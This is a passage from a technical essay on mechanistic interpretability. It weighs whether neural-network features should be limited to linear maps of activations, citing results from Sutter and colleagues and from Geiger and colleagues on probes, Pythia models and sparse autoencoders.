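A single feed-forward step can therefore recover the colour, although a linear probe can't. Attention can also compute products, because it calculates its weights by multiplying weighted sums from two positions. If researchers record activations just before a nonlinear function, as Sutter and colleagues did in their three-layer networks, the next operation is that function, not multiplication by a matrix.

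The argument does show that each unit in a feed-forward step receives a weighted sum of the normalised activations. But this is true of any network, even one with random weights, and it doesn't make those sums the features people care about. It also concerns only what a layer can extract from the activations, while the theorems on sparse features require a stronger assumption.

### Linearity as a fact or a convention

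One can defend the restriction to linear maps as an empirical claim about how networks store information. The best evidence in these experiments comes from the 410-million-parameter Pythia model. An eight-layer nonlinear map gave nearly perfect alignment throughout training, even before the model could do the task. The linear map's accuracy rose roughly as the model learned and approached perfect only at the end, so it seems to depend on something the network acquired. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to read this as support for the linear representation hypothesis, but say they can't formally justify the inference. The linear map's accuracy also sometimes exceeded the model's own, so some of it may have come from the map rather than the network.

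Geiger and colleagues add evidence for linearity from many tasks. In a network trained on hierarchical equality, earlier work found no groups of neurons that matched L and R, but a rotation of the activations was enough to reveal them. Linear methods have also located variables for arithmetic, sentiment, syntax and factual recall. As of 2025, Geiger and colleagues knew of no variable that a pretrained large language model stored nonlinearly and used causally, although some features needed several dimensions. This evidence is strong, but most of the searches allowed only linear maps, so they could not have found variables stored nonlinearly.

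Alternatively, linearity could be a convention that gives "feature" a definite meaning. Geiger and colleagues define implementing an algorithm only relative to a chosen class of maps. They accept that if any map is allowed, every network that meets the theorem's conditions implements every algorithm for its task, but they reply that some of these claims are true without explaining anything. The right class may differ between brains and artificial networks, and between tasks. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) explicitly includes linear maps that never lengthen a vector in its definition of a representation.

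One can defend linearity as a convention on the grounds that some restriction is unavoidable and linear maps are easy to learn, compare and check. The choice need not be arbitrary, because researchers can keep the restriction only where it helps them predict new behaviour. On this view, the circular representation of weekdays is a reason to extend the definition from lines to planes, not a refutation of it.

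Calling only directions features is a convention, which is enough for comparing networks or reporting results. But the uniqueness of sparse features needs the factual claim that the activations are a sparse sum of the variables we started with, and the convention doesn't make that claim true. If a network stores temperature along the curve (z, z²), the convention counts the autoencoder's two directions as features, although neither of them measures temperature.
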